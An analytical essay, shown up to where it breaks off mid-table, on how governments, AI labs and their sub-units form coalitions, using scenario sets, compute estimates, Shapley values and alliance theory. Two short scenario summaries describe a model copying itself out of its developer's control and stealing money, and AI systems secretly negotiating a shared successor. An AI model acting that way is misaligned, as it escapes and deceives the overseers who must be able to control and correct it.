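# Coalitions among governments, companies and their internal units as AI becomes more capable

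## What kinds of coalition are meant, and in what scenarios

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a small number of governments control the territory, chips and laws on which those companies depend. As the systems grow more capable, governments, companies and groups inside both may join forces or break apart. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, ran games in which players acted as presidents, defence ministers, chief executives and heads of AI labs, and found that four kinds of coalition could prove stable:

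- a government with a company inside the same state
- a government with another government
- an organisation with another organisation, for example two companies
- people in sub-roles of different organisations, for example the heads of two AI labs

Avin and colleagues label the results preliminary. They had played only a few games with the version that produced them, and they don't report how often each kind of coalition formed or how long it lasted. The four kinds are still a useful checklist, because a scenario that includes only states will miss three of them. The paper's phrase for the lab heads' coalition, "sub-roles within organizations", is slightly misleading. The game had fixed roles at two companies, Tencent and Alphabet, each with a chief executive and a head of AI lab, so two lab heads who teamed up would be working across companies, possibly without their chief executives' knowledge.

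### Terms

A *coalition* is two or more actors who coordinate their actions for a shared aim, by treaty, contract or informal understanding. One example is Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that works to strengthen AI supply chains. An *alliance* is a coalition with explicit commitments, usually between states. NATO members, for example, have promised by treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Looser coalitions require much less of their members, so a state can sometimes join two rival ones, which it could hardly do with opposed military alliances. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of the rival Chinese group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Chan and Tang (2026) reported in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*.

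A *sub-unit* is a part of a government or company that can act partly on its own, such as a ministry, board, research team or workforce. The US secretary of defense heads one, and had a separate player from the president in the role-play games.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Some developers are *open-weight*, meaning they publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Kazakhstan's planned "data center valley" would provide compute under a deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the chipmaker Nvidia.

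A *middle power* is a state with substantial resources but no leading frontier AI developer, which in practice means a capable state other than the US or China, such as France. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes these countries as unable to compete with the two leaders but keen to influence how AI develops and who governs it, and presents national "sovereign AI" strategies as a possible solution. The US think tank Brookings cites an estimate of almost $286 billion for US private AI investment in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China (a figure that leaves out much state funding), and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach such sums.

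A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could overcome all its rivals combined. The examples are hypothetical, such as a state whose AI could disable every other state's nuclear forces before they fired. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument of those who expect such a lead. In their view, once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good the existing systems are, so whoever has the best ones improves fastest and a small head start grows by itself. The leader then applies its systems to weapons and cyberattack until it can easily neutralise its opponents.

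Others reject one step or another. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work but never yields weapons that let one actor prevail over all the rest. In the "extinction doctrine", progress is just as fast but humans lose control of the result, so no state gets to use its lead. A scenario writer has to assume one of these doctrines, because the choice changes what actors want from each other. If a small lead can become total, the states behind have reason to combine early. If it can't, they have years to bargain. If everyone expects to lose control, even the leader gains from a joint halt.

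### Speed, concentration and visibility

The features of a scenario that matter most for coalitions are how fast capability grows, how concentrated it is, and how visible each actor's progress is to others. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and places them by speed and concentration. In the Centre's web edition, *The future of AI*, either automated research drives rapid growth or progress levels off, and either one dominant actor holds advanced development or several compete. The scenarios don't fit these divisions neatly, and each has two endings. The recurring companies FrontierAI and UnboundAI are invented, one American and one Chinese.

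| Scenario | Speed | Who holds the frontier | A coalition that forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Levels off by late 2026; one ending has a late breakthrough | Many developers, with open models widespread | NATO members coordinate cyber defence after a wave of AI-driven hacking |
| Big AI | Steady; AI agents still need human oversight | Three US companies with about 85% of the world market | The companies jointly press the EU to weaken its data rules |
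| Diplomacy | Fast, until an accident brings limits | A few US companies, with Chinese rivals | The US and China both bar public release of more capable models |
| Arms Race | Fast | Two secret state-backed projects, one American and one Chinese | Each government joins with its own leading developers |
| Take-off | Fastest; AI systems take over AI research | FrontierAI and UnboundAI, well ahead of domestic rivals | China's president brokers a deal that gives UnboundAI five times the compute |

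A given lead matters more when capability grows faster. A follower three months behind has about 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only half if it doubles every three months. Speed also determines which coalitions have time to form. In Diplomacy, a FrontierAI model called Nova copies itself out of the company's control in late 2027 and steals around $140,000. Governments hold a summit within months, but in the better of the two endings they take about four years from the accident to sign a licensing treaty. In Take-off, governments don't have that long. FrontierAI publishes an open-weight agent and UnboundAI responds with its own models two days later, while governments are still asking whether labour markets and infrastructure can cope. These timelines are invented, so I don't treat them as data, but contracts and private understandings do seem to survive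 fast scenarios better than treaties.

A few large actors can reach an understanding more easily than many small ones, and each can make stronger threats. In Big AI's "Silicon Blackmail" ending, the three dominant companies jointly warn that they may withdraw from Europe, and the EU waters down its data rules. Several US states then try to require audits of AI systems that employers and lenders use. Together the states might prefer strict rules, but none wants to lose the service alone, so the companies play them off against one another and keep them from acting as a coalition.

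When many actors hold a capability, a coalition that leaves out even one of them may fail to contain it at all. In one ending of Plateau, an American company publishes a powerful model with safeguards against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks the safeguards, and uncensored copies circulate. The US, the EU and China pass matching laws against open publication of the largest models, but these laws cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

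Özcan and colleagues do not plot visibility, but it determines how several of their scenarios turn out. One assumption of the Arms Race scenario is that "No one can verify what anyone else is doing". In July 2028 China proposes a joint pause on military AI, and the US refuses, arguing that an agreement without reliable verification would be meaningless. One ending is war and the other is a nuclear standoff. A truce follows the standoff and places outside auditors at data centres and chip plants, but each side still suspects the other of hiding facilities.

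Actors inside one country also need to know what the others are doing if they are to form a coalition. In Diplomacy, defence departments know little about what AI companies have built internally, which helps to prevent a streamlined military programme in either the US or China. In Arms Race, only 200 trusted employees and officials know about the American project, and the companies mislead the rest of their staff, which makes it hard for those staff to organise against it. Poor visibility therefore prevents rivals from agreeing on restraint, but it also allows secret partnerships within a country.

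Those partnerships can also crowd out coalitions of sub-units. In the Diplomacy scenario, American, European and Chinese researchers build a common view of AI safety, and leading Chinese scientists attend a summit to which China has no formal invitation. In the Arms Race scenario, the same people are cut off from one another. Prominent Chinese researchers fall silent on social media, and employees of American developers undergo intensive background checks.

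Take-off describes a coalition that is not on the role-play list. In its Loss of Control ending, AI systems with conflicting goals negotiate in secret and agree to build a single successor that pursues a weighted compromise among their goals. A scenario with AI systems that capable would need to include them as players.

### Who leads in December 2026

A few US companies lead in AI capability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among those three companies. Chinese capability is spread over dozens of firms, and the country's open-weight developers are some months behind. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the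 Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Labs may have reached that score earlier in private, so the real lag could be longer. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12. Other states depend on the US, China or both, a condition that García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, call the "N-2 problem".

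The Take-off scenario comes closest to events on one point, since it has a Chinese open-weight developer trailing only the top three American labs by mid-2026. The Plateau scenario has been less accurate. It had progress flattening by late 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above GPT-6 Astra in November.

### The judging procedure

Judging a coalition in a scenario takes five steps. The first is to list the players, splitting a government or company into sub-units wherever one of them could act against the rest. For the US–Chinese limit on releases in Diplomacy, the players are two presidents, the developers on each side, and an American advisory council divided between those who fear AI itself and those who fear China. The second step is to work out who needs whom. Game theory offers two tools for this, the core and the Shapley value. Here each president needs the other's restraint,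 and both need their developers to comply. The third step is to predict which side each player joins, including the developers, who lose sales under the limit. The fourth is to test stability by asking what happens when power shifts or someone cheats. In the Unstable Pause ending, FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new president to reconsider, Washington authorises a "controlled pilot", and Beijing follows within days. The last step is to compare the prediction with evidence from past alliances, role-play games and computer simulations, and to revise it where comparable coalitions held for longer or broke sooner than predicted.

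## Listing the players and working out who needs whom

Actors usually join a coalition to get something they can't supply themselves, so a list of players is most useful when it also records what each one controls. Seven kinds of resource cover most of what matters in AI: chips and chipmaking tools; data centres and power; the weights of trained models and the researchers who produce them; capital; legal authority; armed force; and markets. Players compete for much the same things in Intelligence Rising, a game that Avin and colleagues first described in 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game and reports that players of every kind tried to accumulate researchers, compute and data. Data could be an eighth resource in a scenario about robots, because outsiders can't easily reproduce a factory's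 operating records.

### What each actor controls

Compute is the easiest resource to count. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite photographs of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the visible cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

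Such figures go out of date within weeks. The 7% uses an August estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now puts it at 1,475,000, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. It expects another building at Horinger to start operating in late December, which would bring the share back to 7% (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio of total US to Chinese AI compute at about 9 to 1, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at roughly 7 to 1. The gap between individual labs is much smaller. According to Parrack, a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. The 9 to 1 ratio suits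 scenarios in which US companies pool their chips, and 3.5 to 1 is a better starting point if they stay separate.

AI companies often use chips that other companies own. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes virtually all of their capacity to cloud partners. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor. In May 2026 it took over all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site in Memphis, and it also uses part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. A scenario that counts those chips as Anthropic's has to allow for SpaceX taking them back.

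A resource gives its holder bargaining power only while others cannot replace it. Huawei's main bottleneck is currently high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. A threat to cut off memory would therefore hurt Huawei much less in a scenario set in 2028, when the weaker performance of its chips becomes a bigger constraint. Open weights are an extreme case, because a lab can withhold its next model but can't threaten to withdraw one it has already published. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) notes that most Chinese labs publish their weights, and that developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March.

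Governments can also offer to get data centres running sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates from a financial model that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US site more than $500 million over its life. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less. A government that can get a site connected to the grid a year sooner is therefore offering something worth more than most tax breaks.

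The table applies the seven headings to 2026. Its chip row uses *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), and its capital and law rows use Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

| Resource | Main holders | Position in 2026 | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia; tool, memory and materials suppliers in Europe, Japan and South Korea | Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about a 25th of Nvidia's total compute | Every developer |
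| Data centres and power | US cloud companies; governments that grant permits | Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or 5.5% on the newer figure | OpenAI, Anthropic, most middle powers |
| Weights and researchers | Frontier developers; anyone, for open weights | Freedom Frequency puts the US lead over Chinese labs at six to nine months | Governments, cloud companies |
| Capital | Large US technology companies | Five of them may spend over $700 billion this year; the EU's tender for AI "gigafactories" offers up to €10 billion of public money | Developers, middle powers |
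| Legal authority | Governments, above all the US | A US export order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users | Companies that want licences, permits or protection |
| Armed force | States | Companies have none; Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players use it mostly over Taiwan | Companies, and states that rely on an ally |
| Markets | The US, China, the EU | Nvidia assumes no data-centre revenue from China | Chipmakers and developers |

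The last column matters most for the next step, and many of its entries are mutual dependencies. Brookings describes a Japanese project called Noetra, which has 44 investors and aims to build AI models for robots. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could interfere with it. But US chip production also depends on Japanese materials and equipment. An analyst can compare two such dependencies by estimating how long each side would take to find another supplier. That time has to be judged against the length of the scenario, because a two-year search that is bearable in a slow scenario would take too long in a fast one.

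A market can lose its value as leverage once both sides close it. According to Tom's Hardware, US rules require that Nvidia's H200 chips bought by Chinese customers stay in China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Nvidia had 66% of China's market for AI chips in 2024. Now that it expects to sell nothing there, threatening to shut it out would give Beijing little leverage, though offering to let it back in might give Beijing a lot.

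### When to split an actor

A government or company can enter the table as one player or as several. A sub-unit should get its own row if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Does it hold something that the rest of the organisation can't replace in the time available?
- Can it deal with outsiders on its own?
- Does it gain or lose differently from the rest?

If a unit holds nothing scarce, its superiors can bypass it. If it can't deal with outsiders, it can obstruct but can't join a coalition. If it gains and loses exactly as the rest of its organization does, it has no reason to act separately.

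US states often qualify as separate players. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the site's developer put gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Mississippi could offer a permit that Tennessee couldn't, deal with the company directly, and weigh its own local benefits and drawbacks. In any scenario about money, the European Union needs to be split into its member governments. Its long-term budget requires unanimity, so each government has a veto, and Brookings describes the governments as competing over which country hosts the compute and whose company leads.

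Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is harder to classify as either a separate player or part of Google. It has researchers and models that the rest of Google could not quickly replace. Its interests also differ from those of Google's cloud business, which rents chips to Anthropic that DeepMind cannot use. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's compute. But a lab inside a company can't normally sign a supply contract or a government agreement by itself. Google can be a single player in a scenario about chips or licences, but DeepMind needs its own row if the scenario involves researchers leaving together or lab heads at different companies reaching an understanding.

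### What a coalition is worth

Who needs whom depends on what each player or group could get without the others. Cooperative game theory, which deals with binding agreements, expresses this as a number called the *value of a coalition*, meaning what the members can obtain together without outside help. The unit could be money or the chance of reaching a goal, but it has to be the same for every group. Three players can form seven groups, counting each player alone, and ten can form 1,023, which is a good reason not to split an actor into several players unnecessarily.

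An invented country has a government, G, and two AI labs, L1 and L2. G controls electricity, permits and chip imports, and the labs have the models. Each player alone is worth 0. G with either lab is worth 60, and all three together are worth 100. The two labs together are worth 0 without G, because they have nothing to run their models on.

The *Shapley value* is a player's average added value over all the orders in which players could join the coalition. With three players there are six orders. If G joins first, it adds nothing, because a government alone is worth 0. If it joins after one lab, it adds 60, and if it joins last, it adds the full 100.

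| Order of joining | G adds | L1 adds | L2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, L1, L2 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| G, L2, L1 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| L1, G, L2 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| L2, G, L1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| L1, L2, G | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| L2, L1, G | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

G gets more than both labs combined, because neither lab can do anything without it, while G can manage with only one of them.

The Shapley value measures each player's importance, but some players may still do better by leaving a coalition that divides its gains this way. The *core* is the set of divisions under which no group would do better by leaving. Here G and L1 must together receive at least 60, because they could make 60 by themselves. That leaves at most 40 for L2, and the same reasoning limits L1 to 40. The labs gain nothing by leaving without G, so any division that gives each lab between 0 and 40, and G the rest,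 is in the core. G can therefore receive anything from 20 to 100.

Now suppose the labs build their own power plants and find a foreign host for their chips, so that together they are worth 80 without G. This changes only the two orders in which G arrives last. In those orders, the second lab to join now adds 80, and G adds 20 instead of 100. G's Shapley value drops to 26.7, and each lab's rises to 36.7.

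The core now shrinks further, to a single division of 20 for G and 40 for each lab, because the labs must receive at least 80 between them and neither can have more than 40. The Shapley division is outside the core because it gives the labs 73.3 together, and they could get 80 by leaving.

| Labs' value without G | G's Shapley value | G's share in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.3 | 20 to 100 |
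| 40 | 40.0 | 20 to 60 |
| 70 | 30.0 | 20 to 30 |
| 80 | 26.7 | exactly 20 |
| 90 | 23.3 | none; the core is empty |

If the two labs are worth more than 80 together, the core is empty, so whatever the three players agree on, some pair can do better by breaking away. Say the labs are worth 90 together, and the three start with 20 for G and 40 for each lab. The labs leave and take 45 each. G now has nothing, so it offers L1 50 of the 60 they can make together. L2 then wins L1 back by offering 55 of the labs' 90 and keeps 35, after which G can offer L2 40 and keep 20. These offers and counteroffers can continue indefinitely. The full coalition might still last out of habit or because switching is difficult.

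### A state whose labs need it less

As the labs become more independent, G's Shapley value falls by one point for every three points they gain in what they are worth without it, and the most G can safely claim falls by three. G may not notice at first, because if it was taking 40, it can keep doing so until the labs are worth 60 without it. Beyond that point, its share gives the labs a reason to leave.

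G can respond by offering more, for example by protecting the labs against foreign spies. Parrack argues that frontier labs are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state and would probably need government help. If the labs are worth 90 together without G, G would have to raise the three-way total from 100 to 105 to make a stable division possible again, and its share would then be only 15. G can also use its legal authority to make leaving less attractive, for example by refusing to license the export of model weights. Or it can settle terms early, while the labs still depend on it, although they may not keep the bargain once they are stronger.

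G can also try to keep the labs apart. It keeps 20 points when the labs are worth 80 only because it can work with one lab and leave out the other. If L1 and L2 merged, G's Shapley value would drop from 26.7 to 10, and a stable division could leave it with nothing.

Real labs could build in other countries. In the model by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, the US and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive countries for a data centre, mainly because projects there move fastest. A one-year delay would drop the US to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so the two together would be worth little without their cloud companies. A realistic version of the example needs Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle as a fourth player, which would gain much of the bargaining power that the labs seem to have.

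The choice of players can change the result even if everything else stays the same. In the earlier case where the labs are worth 0 without G, splitting G into two agencies that must both approve any deal gives each agency a Shapley value of 35. Their total is 70, compared with 53.3 for the undivided government, and each lab's value drops to 15. Adding vetoes raises the government's calculated share, but this is only right if the agencies really would refuse deals independently of each other.

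### Winning with few partners

In the example, a second lab always adds something, but many contests have a fixed prize, so each extra partner shrinks the others' shares. The political scientist William Riker studied this case in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). A coalition is *winning* if it controls enough to decide the matter, and it is a *minimal winning coalition* if losing any one member would stop it from winning. Riker argued that players who know each other's strength, and who can gain only at others' expense, will form coalitions just large enough to win. If they are unsure of their strength, they recruit a few more members to be safe.

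This suits a fight over a limited supply of chips, or a race that everyone believes will give one side a decisive strategic advantage. It is a poor fit for supply-chain groups such as Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories, because a member with a mineral deposit or a chip factory adds to what the others can do.

The sociologist William Gamson proposed in *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961) that partners expect to share gains in proportion to the resources they bring. Each player therefore prefers the winning coalition with the fewest total resources, because its own contribution is then a larger part of the whole.

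Suppose three companies hold 45%, 35% and 20% of a country's compute, and any group with more than half can set a technical standard worth 100 to its members. Gamson's rule assumes that partners split the prize in proportion to the compute they contribute. The middle company would get 35/80 of the prize, or about 44, with the largest company, and 35/55, or about 64, with the smallest. The smallest company would get about 31 with the largest and about 36 with the middle one. The rule therefore predicts that the two smaller companies will combine and shut out the largest. The Shapley value is 33.3 for each company, because any two can win and none can win alone.

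These answers differ because Gamson's rule bases shares on what each partner contributes, while the Shapley value bases them on how much the others would lose without that partner. Gamson's rule is the better first guess when contributions are easy to compare, such as money or chips, and the partners see proportional shares as fair. It is of little use between G and the labs, because nobody can say how many chips a permit is worth, so the shares there have to be estimated from what would happen if someone left.

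### Where the method goes wrong

All the divisions above assume that the members can split their gains however they like, but security can't be split that way. Suppose the labs are worth 80 in revenue on their own and the three-way coalition is worth 100, of which 70 is protection against a foreign rival, which benefits G, and only 30 is revenue for the labs. To keep the labs, G has to bring them up to 80 by giving them 50 in some other form, such as contracts, chips or exemptions from rules. If parliament allows it to spend only 20, the labs get 50 in all and leave, even though the coalition was worth more than any alternative and could have held according to the arithmetic of the core. For each coalition in a scenario, it therefore helps to write down what kind of gain each member receives and what it could hand over to the others.

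Security is also hard to withhold from those outside the coalition. A lab that doesn't join but remains in the country is protected from invasion like everyone else, so it has a reason to let others provide that protection.

The other weak point is that the definition of value treats a coalition's worth as fixed whatever outsiders do, when in a race it depends on what they do. In the original numbers, G and L1 are worth 60 together if L2 stays idle. If L2 would instead take its researchers to a rival state, G and L1 might be worth only 30, because they would face a stronger opponent. The most L2 can safely claim then rises from 40 to 70, even though it has no more chips or researchers than before, because leaving it out would do more harm to G and L1.

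Whether a group breaks away can depend on what it expects outsiders to do. If the labs think that G will respond to their departure by cutting off their power and funding a foreign competitor, leaving looks unattractive and many divisions are stable. If they expect G to carry on as before, far fewer divisions are stable. A scenario writer should work out the values under both assumptions, and should also try more than one value for any number that is mostly a guess. In the example, the coalition can hold if the labs are worth 75, but no division is safe if they are worth 85.

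## Predicting which side each player joins

The Shapley value and the core describe what players could gain from working together, but not whom they fear or dislike. A state may turn down the most generous offer because it fears or dislikes the side making it. Scholars of international relations have disagreed for decades about how states choose between rivals, and their answers lead to different forecasts of what states will do if one of them pulls ahead in AI.

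### Power, threat, profit and delay

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states care most about keeping their position. No world government protects them, so a state that grows much stronger than the rest endangers the others. They therefore tend to join the weaker of two coalitions. Political scientists call this *balancing*, and they call joining the stronger side *bandwagoning*. On Waltz's account, a large American lead in AI should push other capable states, even friendly ones, towards China or towards each other.

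That forecast stretches the theory somewhat. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, note that Waltz explains features of the whole international system, such as why balances of power keep forming, and that this fits poorly with how others use his theory. A balance against the US could form even if nobody could predict whether India would join it. Christensen and Snyder add that leaders who think attack has the advantage tie themselves closely to allies, because an ally's quick defeat would leave them exposed, while leaders who think defence has the advantage let others do the resisting. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage resembles the belief that attack has the advantage, so it gives the states behind the leader in AI another reason to combine early. Without that belief, each is more likely to wait for another state to pay for an alternative to the leader's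 AI.

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. The threat depends on how powerful that state is, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it appears. Walt uses this to explain why the US could assemble a Cold War alliance much stronger than the Soviet Union's, which would be odd if states allied against power alone.

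This means that two equally large AI leads can have opposite effects. Japan is close to China and far from the US, so a Chinese lead would probably alarm it more than an American one. An American lead could become just as alarming if the US began using its models to break into allies' networks, even if the models were no more capable than before. Distance protects a state less against cyberattacks than against armies, so proximity should count for less in a scenario where AI is mainly a cyber weapon.

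Walt expects some bandwagoning. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) summarises his conditions: it is somewhat more likely if a state is weak, if it has no credible allies, or if a war has reached the "mopping-up" stage. All three could hold late in a fast AI scenario. A small state with no chips of its own, whose only other possible partner is two years behind, gains little by resisting a leader that everyone expects to win. The same state might have balanced against it a year earlier.

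Schweller argues that states balance to protect what they have and bandwagon to get what they want, so they can bandwagon even when they face no threat. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly for a share of the spoils, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 for much the same reason. Schweller thinks the key factor is whether a state is satisfied with its position, because dissatisfied states join a rising power willingly. The AI equivalent is a government that sides with the AI leader for cheap chips, new data centres or early access to models, and that might leave for a better offer.

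*Hedging* means keeping ties with both sides and putting off the choice between them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with one power on only some matters, and mediate between rival sets of rules. Tran attributes this to uncertainty about which AI technology will prevail, whose rules will become global norms, and which partner will still be supplying chips in a few years. An early choice may tie a government to systems that are incompatible with everyone else's.

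Hedging may also bring influence. Tran argues that because the US and China can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a capable state that both trust can offer to audit or certify systems. But this only works while both countries tolerate it. Tran also acknowledges that staying non-aligned is harder now than it was in the Cold War, because so many networks of trade, technology and finance connect states to both sides.

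### How good the evidence for balancing is

Walt's main evidence comes from 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, which involved 86 decisions by individual states. Balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Shared ideology mattered less, and many alliances that looked ideological were cases of balancing. Foreign aid had little effect by itself. This is relevant to AI scenarios because chip and data-centre deals could play the part that arms shipments played in the Cold War. If Walt is right, such deals can strengthen an alignment between players that already face a shared threat, but they will rarely create an alignment.

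Schweller objects that Walt counted only states that were already under threat. Walt defines both balancing and bandwagoning as responses to danger, so a state that joins the stronger side for profit is not counted. Schweller borrows Arnold Wolfers's image of people running for the exits of a burning house. Their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if the house weren't on fire. A harder test would be whether states balance even when nobody directly threatens them.

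This is a serious problem in applying Walt's results to AI, since many governments don't yet feel threatened by another state's AI. Schweller's account seems a better starting point for predicting which side those governments will join, at least until they feel threatened.

Another critic, Steven David, who studies alliances in the developing world, argues that leaders balance against whatever is most likely to remove them from power, including threats at home, and may appease a hostile foreign power to do so. David calls this *omnibalancing*. Schweller thinks it fits Walt's theory well enough, because the leaders are still resisting the most dangerous threat. But omnibalancing changes some forecasts. A president who fears a coup might accept surveillance systems from a foreign government that the army regards as the enemy. The president and the army would then need separate rows in the list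 of players.

Balancing has also failed in the region that Walt studied. Gause points out in *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* that other local powers did not form an effective alliance against Iran after the Arab uprisings of 2011, even though Iran had gained the most. Gause attributes this largely to ideology, since rulers also feared the political ideas of the governments they would have had to work with. Two states that fear a leader in AI may likewise fail to ally if each sees the other's political system as a danger at home.

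With four accounts available, almost any outcome will fit one of them. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, Vasquez (1997) complained that scholars of balancing had responded to contrary evidence by adding new concepts, until their theories together made contradictory predictions, as in the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose". Walt and Schweller both published replies defending their work. A scenario writer can avoid picking an account to fit the outcome by choosing one for each player in advance and noting what would count against it. If France is balancing against threats, for example, a generous American offer of chips should have little effect on which side it joins, but an American cyberattack should have a large one.

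### Scoring every possible line-up

These accounts deal with one state's choice at a time, but each choice depends on where the others go. Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett proposed a way to handle them all together in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). It needs two sets of numbers. Every actor has a *size*, and every pair of actors has a *propensity*, which is positive if the two tend to work together and negative if they tend to clash. The calculation has four steps:

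1. Place each actor in one of two opposing blocs.
2. For every pair in different blocs, multiply the two sizes by each other and by the pair's propensity.
3. Add up the results. The total is the *energy* of that line-up.
4. Do the same for all other line-ups. The theory predicts the one with the lowest energy.

The energy is E = Σ sᵢ × sⱼ × pᵢⱼ, where s is size, p is propensity and the sum covers every pair of actors i and j in different blocs. Separating two friends raises the energy and separating two enemies lowers it, so low energy means that friends are mostly together and enemies mostly apart. Pairs of large actors affect the total most.

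The theory is called "landscape" because each line-up can be pictured as a place on a map, with its energy as the height. Actors move one at a time, and each switches sides if that reduces its own discomfort, which is the sum of size times propensity over everyone in the other bloc. Because any two actors have the same propensity toward each other, a switch changes the total energy by the actor's size times the change in its discomfort. Every switch therefore lowers the total energy, and since the number of line-ups is finite, the switching must eventually stop. Bargaining over shares has no such stopping point when the core is empty, but landscape theory leaves shares out.

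The moves may end in a valley that isn't the lowest. No actor there wants to switch sides alone, although two might both be better off if they switched together. Which valley the actors reach depends on where they started, so a scenario writer should look for all the valleys, not only the lowest.

### Tests on European states and computer companies

Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on 17 European states before the Second World War. They measured each state's size with a 1936 index of population, industry and military strength. They estimated propensities by combining five factors with equal weight: ethnic conflict, border disputes, recent wars, religion and type of government. Seventeen states can divide into two blocs in 65,536 ways, counting the case where all are on one side. They found two valleys. One matched the wartime sides except for Poland and Portugal, which were wrongly placed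 with Germany. The other put the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Greece against all the other states.

Only 154 of the 65,536 possible line-ups contain two errors or fewer. A random guess would do that well about once in 425 tries, or once in about 213 if it were allowed two guesses, as the theory was. That is impressive, but the theory misplaced Poland, and Germany's invasion of Poland started the war in Europe. A planner who trusted the theory would have been wrong about where the fighting would begin. The theory also put the Soviet Union with Britain and France, which was right only from June 1941. The Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany in August 1939, so for nearly two years this forecast would have looked badly mistaken.

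In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995), Axelrod, Will Mitchell and three colleagues applied a similar method to computer companies. In 1988, these companies were choosing between UNIX International and the Open Software Foundation, two groups that promoted competing standards for the UNIX operating system. The researchers assumed that a company prefers a large group, because a widely used standard is worth more, but dislikes being in a group with rivals, especially close ones. Nine companies can split into two groups in 256 ways. Two of these splits were stable, and one of the two placed every company except IBM in the group it actually joined.

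This result is weaker evidence than the European test, since a random pair of guesses would do as well about once in 13 tries. But the companies were all competitors, as frontier developers are, and the model still sorted most of them correctly. For a scenario in which AI labs choose between two safety standards, the assumptions about group size and close rivals are probably a better starting point than those about borders or religion.

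### A four-player example

This invented example has four players, few enough to work through by hand. The US has size 4, China has size 3, Europe has size 2, and the Gulf states, treated as one player, have size 1. The right-hand column shows how much each pair adds to the energy if the two players are in different blocs.

| Pair | Size × size | Propensity | Added if apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China | 12 | −2 | −24 |
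| US–Europe | 8 | +1 | +8 |
| US–Gulf | 4 | +1 | +4 |
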